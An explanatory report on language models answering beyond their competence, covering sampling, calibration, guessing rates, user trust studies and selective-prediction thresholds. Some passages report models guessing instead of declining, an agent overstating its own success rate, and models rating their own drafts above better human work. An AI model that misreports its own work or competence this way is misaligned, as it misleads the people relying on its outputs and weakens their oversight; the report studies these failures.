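# The gap between what language models will accept and what they can do well

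## Why a language model gives an answer to any input

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People bring these systems everything from spelling questions to open problems in mathematics. The model usually responds with fluent text, whether the request is well within its abilities or far beyond them.

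A user therefore cannot tell what a model's limits are from its interface. In *Envisioning*, a study of how people write requests to language models, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) use the term "capability gap" for one part of this difficulty, which is that people do not know what to expect in the output. Engineers have the same trouble on a larger scale, because a program that sends thousands of requests to a model needs a signal of which results to trust. The main question of this field is whether a system can supply that signal about itself, and the question arises from the way a model turns text into an answer.

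### From text to answer

A model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contained only whole words, some inputs would fail at this step, because a word-level vocabulary cannot handle new words (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*).

Byte-level tokenizers can encode any text because they start from bytes, the 256 values in which computers store text. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which documents a model for the Ugandan language Luganda, describes how to build one. The vocabulary begins with the 256 byte values and a few special markers. An algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text, adds the merged pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary holds 8,192 entries. Common words tend to become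 single tokens, while a string nobody has typed before breaks into smaller pieces, at worst into single bytes. The tokenizer can therefore encode a misspelt recipe, a chess position, corrupted code or a question about a person who never lived.

The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode it looks up a list of numbers for each token, adds numbers that mark the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. The last step produces one score $z_i$ for each vocabulary entry $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

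$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Every exponential is positive and the division makes the total 1, so any set of scores gives a valid distribution. The model does the same arithmetic for a hard question as for an easy one. The only condition on the input is length, since many models have a fixed maximum.

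A sampling procedure then draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. Developers rarely sample from the whole distribution, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why. Among some 50,000 tokens, the implausible ones might together hold 3% of the probability. The chance of drawing at least one of them in 500 draws is then $1 - 0.97^{500}$, which is almost 1. To avoid this, developers exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

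Truncation still leaves the model at least one token to choose from. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a formal definition in which a truncation rule maps every distribution to a non-empty set of tokens. These rules also filter for plausible text, which may not be correct. If a wrong answer is the most probable continuation, removing the least probable tokens makes it even more probable.

Generation stops when the sampler draws a special end token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that in a transformer the probability of this token never falls below some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, however long the text grows. The chance of running past $n$ tokens is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, so sampling from the full distribution ends in a finite string. Truncating the distribution can exclude the end token and remove that guarantee, in which case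 a length cap is needed to stop generation. Occasionally the end token comes first and the reply is empty. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a developer documentation page for the Claude models, describes such cases, which arise mostly after a tool has returned its result and are not particularly related to the difficulty of the input.

No step in this sequence compares the task with what the model can do. The probabilities measure only how likely each continuation of the text is. The sampler treats a nearly flat distribution, which might indicate a hard question, in the same way as a sharply peaked one. The layers may well compute an estimate of success along the way, and a good deal of research tries to extract it, but the standard procedure has no step that reads such an estimate and halts. A model can decline only by generating a sentence such as "I don't know", which is one possible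 continuation among many. The probability of that sentence depends on training, which has often rewarded guessing, and in practice models rarely decline.

### Calculators, typed interfaces and classifiers

A pocket calculator shows an error when someone divides by zero. A function that expects a date rejects the word "banana" before running any of its code. In both cases, engineers wrote the rule for what to accept alongside the procedure that does the work. If the calculator accepts an expression, it will almost certainly evaluate it correctly to the digits on its display. Anthony Bucci contrasted a calculator's well-defined set of uses with chatbots' "open-ended set of unspecified use cases" in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in 2023. A language model accepts everything, so the fact that it accepts a request doesn't indicate how good the result will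 be.

Companies put a typed interface around their models, and it rejects some requests. For example, a request to Claude that leaves out a required tool result fails with an error. The interface checks the structure of a request but not its difficulty. Every successful response carries a code for why generation stopped. Anthropic lists seven reasons: the reply was complete, it hit the length limit, it reached a stop sequence the developer had set, the model called a tool, a tool loop paused, the model declined, or the context window was full. OpenAI's *Chat* reference page lists five codes, which cover natural stops, length, content filtering and tool calls. Neither list has a code for a task beyond the model's ability, so a correct proof and a flawed one both come back as normal completions. OpenAI also warns developers that the arguments a model writes for a tool may be malformed or include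 invented parameters, and advises them to validate the arguments in their own code.

A classifier, in Phuong and Hutter's definition, estimates the probability of each class in a fixed set, given the text. A spam filter that receives a knitting pattern must still return "spam" or "not spam", because it has no other output. Its designers could add a third label for anything else. A language model doesn't need an extra label, because it can already write a sentence declining to answer. But it may not tend to give that sentence a high probability when it should, so declining is at least partly a matter of training.

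### Competence as a success rate

Because sampling is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. "Can it do this task?" then has no yes-or-no answer, and a rate serves better. *Competence* below means a model's probability of success on a task, under a stated way of running the model and checking the result. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define such a rate for questions with a known answer $y^*$:

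$$s(\pi, q) = \Pr_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\text{parser}(a) = y^*\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\pi$ is the model together with its sampling settings, $a$ is one sampled response, and the parser extracts the final answer from it. If a model solves a competition problem in 35 of 50 attempts, its estimated competence is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.06. With only five attempts, the standard error would be about 0.2, too large to distinguish a problem the model usually solves from one it solves about half the time. More attempts cost more money, though, and Lugoloobi and colleagues made 50 attempts per problem with small models but only five with the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

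The definition includes the phrase "a stated way of running the model" because competence depends on how the model is run. On the same problem, where competence is 0.7 for a single attempt, a system that makes five independent attempts and returns the most common answer succeeds at least 84% of the time. If success means that at least one of the five attempts is right, the figure is 99.8%, but that helps only someone who can identify the right one. Measured differences are often smaller. With a majority vote over five attempts, GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.6% of the mathematics problems at its low reasoning setting and 92.0% at its high one.

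How well a model appears to do also depends on whether its answers are checked correctly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. On the remaining 26, the agents' accuracy was markedly higher and their confidence looked better justified. A wrong answer key makes an agent that confidently solves a task look overconfident.

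Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with sampling randomness set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. A single success is therefore weak evidence of competence, even for recent models.

### Three reasons for not answering

A system may withhold an answer for any of three reasons, which can look much the same to the user. The question may have no answer, as when someone asks for an invented person's telephone number. It may have an answer that this model will probably get wrong but another model or a specialist would get right. Or a policy may forbid the answer, whether or not the model could produce it.

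Papers use "abstention" and "refusal" inconsistently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes reasons for not answering that lie in the query, in the model's knowledge and in human values, but uses "abstention" for all of them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "refusal" for both knowledge and safety. Its test questions for knowledge-based refusals mention fictional or otherwise unsupported things, so no one could answer them and they reveal little about the limits of a particular model. Below, *abstention* means not giving an answer because it is likely to be wrong or because none exists, and *refusal* means not giving an answer because a policy forbids it.

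A refusal is poor evidence of what a model can do. When Claude's safety classifiers block a reply, the response includes the policy category that triggered the block, and Anthropic tells developers that retrying on another Claude model will usually get a response. This section is about the other reason to decline a request, which is that a particular model can't do the task.

Unanswerable questions serve here only as evidence. They are convenient because any confident answer to one is a mistake, so nobody has to estimate a success rate first. But spotting them is a separate skill from recognizing answerable questions that the model will get wrong, as Wagner (2026) found in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* with five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner trained a readout of each model's internal activations to detect unanswerable questions. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the average standardized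 score was 0.90 for questions the model answered correctly, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The readout picked out the unanswerable questions but gave almost no hint of which answerable ones the model would miss. These are small models, and simple word counts could also detect many of the unanswerable questions in that benchmark. Still, a model that declines unanswerable questions may be no better at recognizing answerable ones that are too hard for it.

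### Calibration and discrimination

To abstain from tasks beyond its ability, a system needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed at each one, usually as a confidence between 0 and 1. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the actual success rate. A well-calibrated system succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. *Discrimination* is the ability to assign higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

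Suppose a model succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks and gives "35%" as its confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 35% of the tasks marked 35% succeed. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) points out that any constant prediction equal to the average outcome is calibrated by definition. But the model's confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 0.5, because all 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs of a success and a failure are ties. The confidence is also useless for deciding when to abstain, since a system with a threshold of 30% would attempt every task and one with a threshold of 40% would attempt none.

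A model that attaches 90% confidence to each of the 35 tasks it gets right and 80% to each of the 65 it gets wrong has terrible calibration but an AUROC of 1. Anyone who learns to set the threshold at 85% can separate all its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Here the model with a constant 35% confidence scores better, at 0.23 against 0.42, even though its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

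In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 100 software tasks, of which it completed 35%. When the same model reviewed the finished work, it estimated a 73% chance of success on average. The AUROC, which measures how well those estimates separated successes from failures, was 0.58, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance (0.5). A standard statistical correction, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction keeps the tasks in the same order of confidence, so it reduces overconfidence without helping to identify the tasks that failed.

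Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, it barely changed, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

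## How far models answer beyond what they do well

A model that can answer anything might still decline most of the questions it would get wrong. To check, researchers ask many questions with known answers and sort the responses into right answers, wrong answers and non-answers. An ordinary benchmark score counts only the right answers, so a model that guesses at everything can score the same as one that declines whenever it would have been wrong, although the second would be much safer to rely on.

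### Fewer non-answers, more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, classified the responses of 32 models as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Ten models came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. They ranged from the small versions of GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023). Some were "raw" models that had only learned to predict text. Others were trained further to follow instructions, in many cases with human ratings of their answers.

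The models worked on five types of task:

- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the most populous city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, for example extracting the domain from an email address or listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order

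Each task came in 15 phrasings, since a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another. The researchers also rated every question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using a survey of how often people expected the average person to fail it.

Larger models with more instruction training gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided answering much less often. In the GPT series, avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model tuned on human feedback. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. A comparison of raw and tuned versions of LLaMA and BLOOM models with the same original training data helped separate the effect of tuning from that of size. The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and got far more wrong. Size also had an effect, since the share of wrong answers among raw models grew with the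 amount of computation used in training.

Zhou and colleagues summarize the pattern with a ratio. If $i$ is the number of incorrect answers and $a$ the number of avoidant ones, then

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{a+i}$$

is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its guessing rate is 30/40, or 75%. If a later version answers 70 correctly, gets 30 wrong and never declines, its accuracy has improved by ten points while its guessing rate has risen to 100%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see nothing but progress.

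The early models' higher rate of avoidance doesn't show that they were better at detecting questions they couldn't answer. Besides abstentions, the "avoidant" category includes refusals on ethical grounds and text that isn't an answer at all, which raw models often produced because they were continuing the prompt. In the tuned models, a larger share of the remaining avoidant responses were statements such as "I don't know", which Zhou and colleagues count as a good sign, but there were too few of them to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

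Accuracy dropped steadily as questions got harder, but avoidance mostly stayed flat, correlating with difficulty only weakly and in a few combinations of model and task. The extra failures on hard questions were nearly all wrong answers. A model that could identify the questions it was likely to get wrong would have declined more often as difficulty rose.

The models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty level of any task, after a correction for lucky guesses in the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was close to perfect only on the easier science questions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers and answer "3913 + 92 =" but fails at "Add 3913 and 92". A user who has seen it add 50-digit numbers correctly has no reason to check its answer to such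 a simple question.

In a separate survey, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Accepting a wrong answer as correct is the dangerous mistake, and it was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which people can check quickly by doing the sum or counting the letters. In the other three tasks, people did not reliably catch errors at any level of difficulty. Even when they recognized a question as hard, they often accepted a wrong answer. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might well do better in their own field.

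These models are now old, with GPT-4 more than three years behind current systems, and the study left out models that call external tools or use sophisticated reasoning techniques. Newer tests are needed to show whether today's models still guess as readily.

### Guessing rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalized wrong answers. The firm argued that grading without such a penalty gives developers a reason to make their models attempt every question. At launch, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

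Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", meaning a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. The published scores fit the ratio Zhou and colleagues used, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

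Because the denominator excludes questions the model got right, a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The number of wrong answers also depends on accuracy. AA-Omniscience also has an overall score from −100 to 100, which does not penalize declining, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. For the two Gemini models, this score matches the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same holds for Claude Opus 5.5, its overall score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The results per 100 questions would then be roughly as follows.

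| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers, but about one in five of its answers was wrong. Argon left half the questions unanswered, but the answers it gave were nearly always right. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, as in the firm's score, Carbon comes first. Argon would overtake Carbon only if a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as a right one did good.

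A low guessing rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because a model can reach 0% by declining every question, including those it could have answered. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall score, the lowest guessing rate on the firm's list was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The two Gemini models are more impressive because they combine low rates with substantial knowledge. Even so, these figures don't show how many of its 50 unanswered questions Argon would have got right if it had tried.

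Newer models do not always guess less than older ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. In October it revised the test, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones, and correcting those that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% on the revised test, so the revision probably explains little of the difference between GPT-6 Astra and later models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often on the revised test, at 59%. Google's newer model also had a higher rate than its predecessor, although it was still low. Developers can clearly build capable models that decline far more often than GPT-4 did.

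These rates are for factual questions, where a made-up answer has little value. Artificial Analysis notes that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software features. A programmer with good tests loses little when a model tries something beyond its ability, because the tests will usually expose a failure. The gap does the most harm where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

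Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*, gave twelve models multiple-choice medical questions, some with the correct option removed. The models kept giving confident answers even to those questions. A good exam score is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when the right diagnosis isn't among the possibilities it is given. As with other unanswerable questions, the result does not show how well the models judge ordinary exam questions.

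### Why users cannot see the boundary

If models attempt too much, people might compensate by giving them only suitable tasks. To do that, they need to predict where a model will succeed, usually from only a few earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these predictions. They use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about its answer to another.

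The survey participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, and covered subjects such as mathematics, law and literature, as well as reasoning puzzles chosen to be hard for models. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. An answer about Japanese literature, for example, may seem irrelevant to a question about physics. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to pick most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

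People's revisions followed consistent patterns, which a program could partly predict from the text of the two questions. But a pattern that holds for people can fail for language models. For example, someone who can do college physics can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, so it is natural to assume the same of a model.

This can make a stronger model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues define the performance that a person actually gets from a model $f$ as

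$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the probability that the person gives question $x$ to the model, and $t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a model that answers more of them correctly always scores higher. Here the questions themselves depend on the model, because people give more work to a model that has impressed them.

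Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn earlier. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. After a short trial, the user correctly decides to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets all ten questions right. The second model has solved some multivariable calculus, so the user trusts it with all thirty questions, and it gets twenty right. Its success rate is 67%, against 100% for the weaker model.

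The stronger model produced ten extra right answers along with ten wrong ones, so the user is worse off with it than with the weaker model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey data. When they combined their model of human beliefs with the performance of real language models, larger models performed better where mistakes did little harm. Where mistakes did a lot of harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a brief interaction left people overconfident about them.

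That comparison was partly a simulation, because the survey asked about unnamed, hypothetical models and the researchers worked out from the answers which questions people would hand over. Someone who uses one assistant every day may learn its weaknesses better than a person who has seen a single answer, but that knowledge goes out of date whenever the developer replaces the model.

Zhou and colleagues found that people's sense of a question's difficulty correlated well with model accuracy in almost all the models and tasks they tested. Models are therefore more likely to fail on questions that look hard to people. But this holds only on average, so it doesn't identify a range of questions that a user can safely leave unchecked.

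### Consultants working with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that measured how work can suffer when people can't see where AI's abilities end. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. "Jagged frontier" means that two tasks can seem equally difficult to a person although AI helps with one and makes the results worse on the other.

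Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on writing good prompts. About half the consultants received work that suited GPT-4, and the others received a problem that did not. Senior staff at the firm designed both tasks to be realistic and similarly complex. Good performance could count towards the consultants' bonuses, so they had a reason to try hard.

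The suitable work consisted of 18 small tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. With GPT-4, consultants completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster on average. On a scale of 1 to 10, human graders gave the answers an average of 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the training materials. Consultants who had done poorly on the baseline task gained the most, but the stronger half improved too.

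For the unsuitable problem, consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong answer if someone simply pasted in the instructions and files. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training materials. Together, the two groups with AI did 19 percentage points worse than the group without it.

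The training materials may have worsened the results, although the difference between the two groups with AI was only weakly significant. Consultants who received the materials also spent the least time on the problem, about 26 minutes compared with 38 for those without AI. Perhaps the prompting lessons made them more confident in the tool without teaching them when to distrust it.

The mistakes were also harder to notice. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They gave higher ratings to consultants with GPT-4 than to those without it, even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. A manager who judged the analysis by how well it was written would have trusted the wrong recommendations more when GPT-4 had helped to write them.

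The 19-point loss comes from a single problem, which the researchers designed to defeat a model from spring 2023 and adjusted through several rounds of testing until it did, so it doesn't estimate AI's effect on consulting work in general. A current model might well solve the problem. About 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 still got the right answer, so most of them presumably either noticed the model's error or didn't rely on its conclusion. The experiment does show that a tool that reaches the limit of its ability without any visible sign can mislead skilled people working in their own field with money at stake.

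### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Published benchmark scores can show someone choosing a model which ones are stronger overall, but they may reveal little about how well those models would do a particular organization's tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

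A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

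The 17-point gap comes from only a few tasks from one organization, so it might be quite different elsewhere. But there are good reasons to expect such gaps. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmark tasks tend to be easy to grade, that designers often set their difficulty by what earlier models could do, and that developers sometimes train for them. Real work also requires a model to gather context and decide what matters. In the November test, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

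The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An organization that asked one of them whether the model's draft was good enough or a person should do the job would have received biased advice. Better advice would require a confidence score that is lower for tasks the model fails, and a rule for when a low score should stop it from answering.

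## Selective prediction: answering only above a set confidence

A system that uses selective prediction answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. The confidence score may come from the answer itself or from an estimate made before the model attempts the task. Either way, someone has to choose the threshold, based on how serious mistakes would be and how well the score has matched results so far.

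### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective system as a pair of functions. The predictor $f$ produces an answer for every input $x$. The selector $g$ returns 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain. With a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ and a threshold $\theta$, the selector is

$$g_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

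A language model already works as a predictor, and the selector supplies the check that ordinary text generation lacks.

Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, $\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$. Selective risk is the error rate among those requests:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Like the guessing rate, selective risk can be very low simply because a system answers almost nothing, so it means little without the coverage.

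Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests. Its model has a 95% chance of success on each of 600 easy requests, 70% on each of 300 medium ones and 30% on each of 100 hard ones, and its confidence matches these rates. With a threshold of 0.9, the system answers only the easy requests, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises coverage to 90% and risk to 13.3%. With no threshold, the system answers everything and gets 19% wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

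The area under this curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the example, it is about 0.075 if the system breaks ties in confidence at random. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, with an area of 0.19. An oracle that rejected wrong answers first could answer 81% of requests without a mistake, and its area would be 0.02.

The area also depends on how accurate the model is. A model that gets 5% of requests wrong has an area of 0.05 even if its confidence scores are random, so a lower area doesn't always mean a better confidence score. The area is also an average that includes levels of coverage nobody would choose. It is therefore useful to know how many requests a system can answer at one fixed error rate. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports this figure alongside the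 area.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, plotted risk-coverage curves for six language models that checked scientific claims and answered biomedical questions. The models differed little in accuracy when they never abstained, but withholding low-confidence answers cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage. The confidence score came from a separate model that compared parts of each claim with written evidence, so the result does not show that the six models could judge their own answers.

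### Chow's rule

The best point on the curve depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957 for machines that recognize written characters and published a fuller analysis in 1970. His rule for when to abstain follows from comparing the expected loss from answering with the expected loss from abstaining.

Let a wrong answer cost $W$, an abstention cost $A$ and a right answer cost nothing. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, while abstaining always costs $A$. Answering is cheaper when

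$$(1-p)W < A, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{A}{W}$$

If an error costs \$50 and a human review costs \$5, the system should answer when its chance of success is above 90%. If a review cost \$25, the threshold would fall to 50%. Once a review costs as much as an error, the system should answer everything.

Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that endorsing a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one. Under Chow's rule, endorsing and rejecting then have different confidence thresholds. If a review costs \$5, a wrong endorsement \$50 and a wrong rejection \$20, the system needs 90% confidence to endorse a claim and 75% to reject it. Abdaljalil and colleagues also assign no penalty to abstaining. Under Chow's rule, this would raise the threshold to 100%, and the system would answer only when certain. They therefore treat coverage as a separate constraint.

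The table applies the \$50 and \$5 costs to the 1,000 requests, assuming that human reviewers make no mistakes. The last column shows what happens if the model succeeds on 70% of the easy requests but its confidence is still 95%.

| Requests the system answers | Wrong answers expected | Human reviews | Expected cost | Cost if success on easy requests is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 190 | 0 | \$9,500 | \$17,000 |
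| Easy and medium | 120 | 100 | \$6,500 | \$14,000 |
| Easy only | 30 | 400 | \$3,500 | \$11,000 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | \$5,000 | \$5,000 |

Under Chow's rule, the company lets the model answer only the easy requests, which costs \$3,500 and saves \$1,500 compared with reviewing everything. But if the true success rate on those requests is 70%, the model gives 180 wrong answers and the cost rises to \$11,000, more than twice the cost of reviewing everything. Even five points of overconfidence, meaning a true rate of 90%, would eliminate the saving.

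Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence because it compares the score itself with $1 - A/W$, whereas the risk-coverage curve depends only on how the score ranks requests. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with the related result that, if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the probability of its most likely class is the best score to threshold. The 2026 paper also explains that this result is hard to use for free-form text because there is no fixed list of possible answers over which to normalize the probabilities, and two differently worded answers may mean the same thing.

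It can also be hard to quantify how bad a mistake or an unnecessary abstention would be. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. They suggest choosing a maximum error rate instead, then looking for the threshold that gives the most coverage within that limit.

### Setting a threshold from checked examples

A company can measure how its model performs at each threshold on held-out data, which are examples with known answers that were not used to train the model. It can then pick the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate on these examples within the limit, but a good result on a small sample may be luck. A system with a true error rate of 10% has a 12% chance of answering 20 requests in a row without a mistake.

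Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for luck by calculating an upper bound on the true error rate. If the system answers $n$ held-out examples and gets $k$ wrong, the bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. Any higher rate would make so few errors less likely. With $\delta = 0.05$, a system must answer at least 29 examples without a mistake before the bound falls below 10%.

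Their procedure for finding a threshold has four steps:

1. Sort the $m$ held-out examples by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle example, count the errors at or above it, and calculate the bound.
3. If the bound is within the limit, try a lower threshold to answer more requests. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Repeat, halving the range of candidates each time, for about $\log_2 m$ rounds.

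With 5,000 examples this takes 13 rounds. Each round is another chance for a lucky result, so the procedure divides $\delta$ by the number of rounds. This guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the held-out examples, the true selective risk is no higher than the calculated bound. The $1-\delta$ is not the chance that any particular answer is right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, their classifier got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered everything. With the error rate limited to 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they could guarantee a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five.

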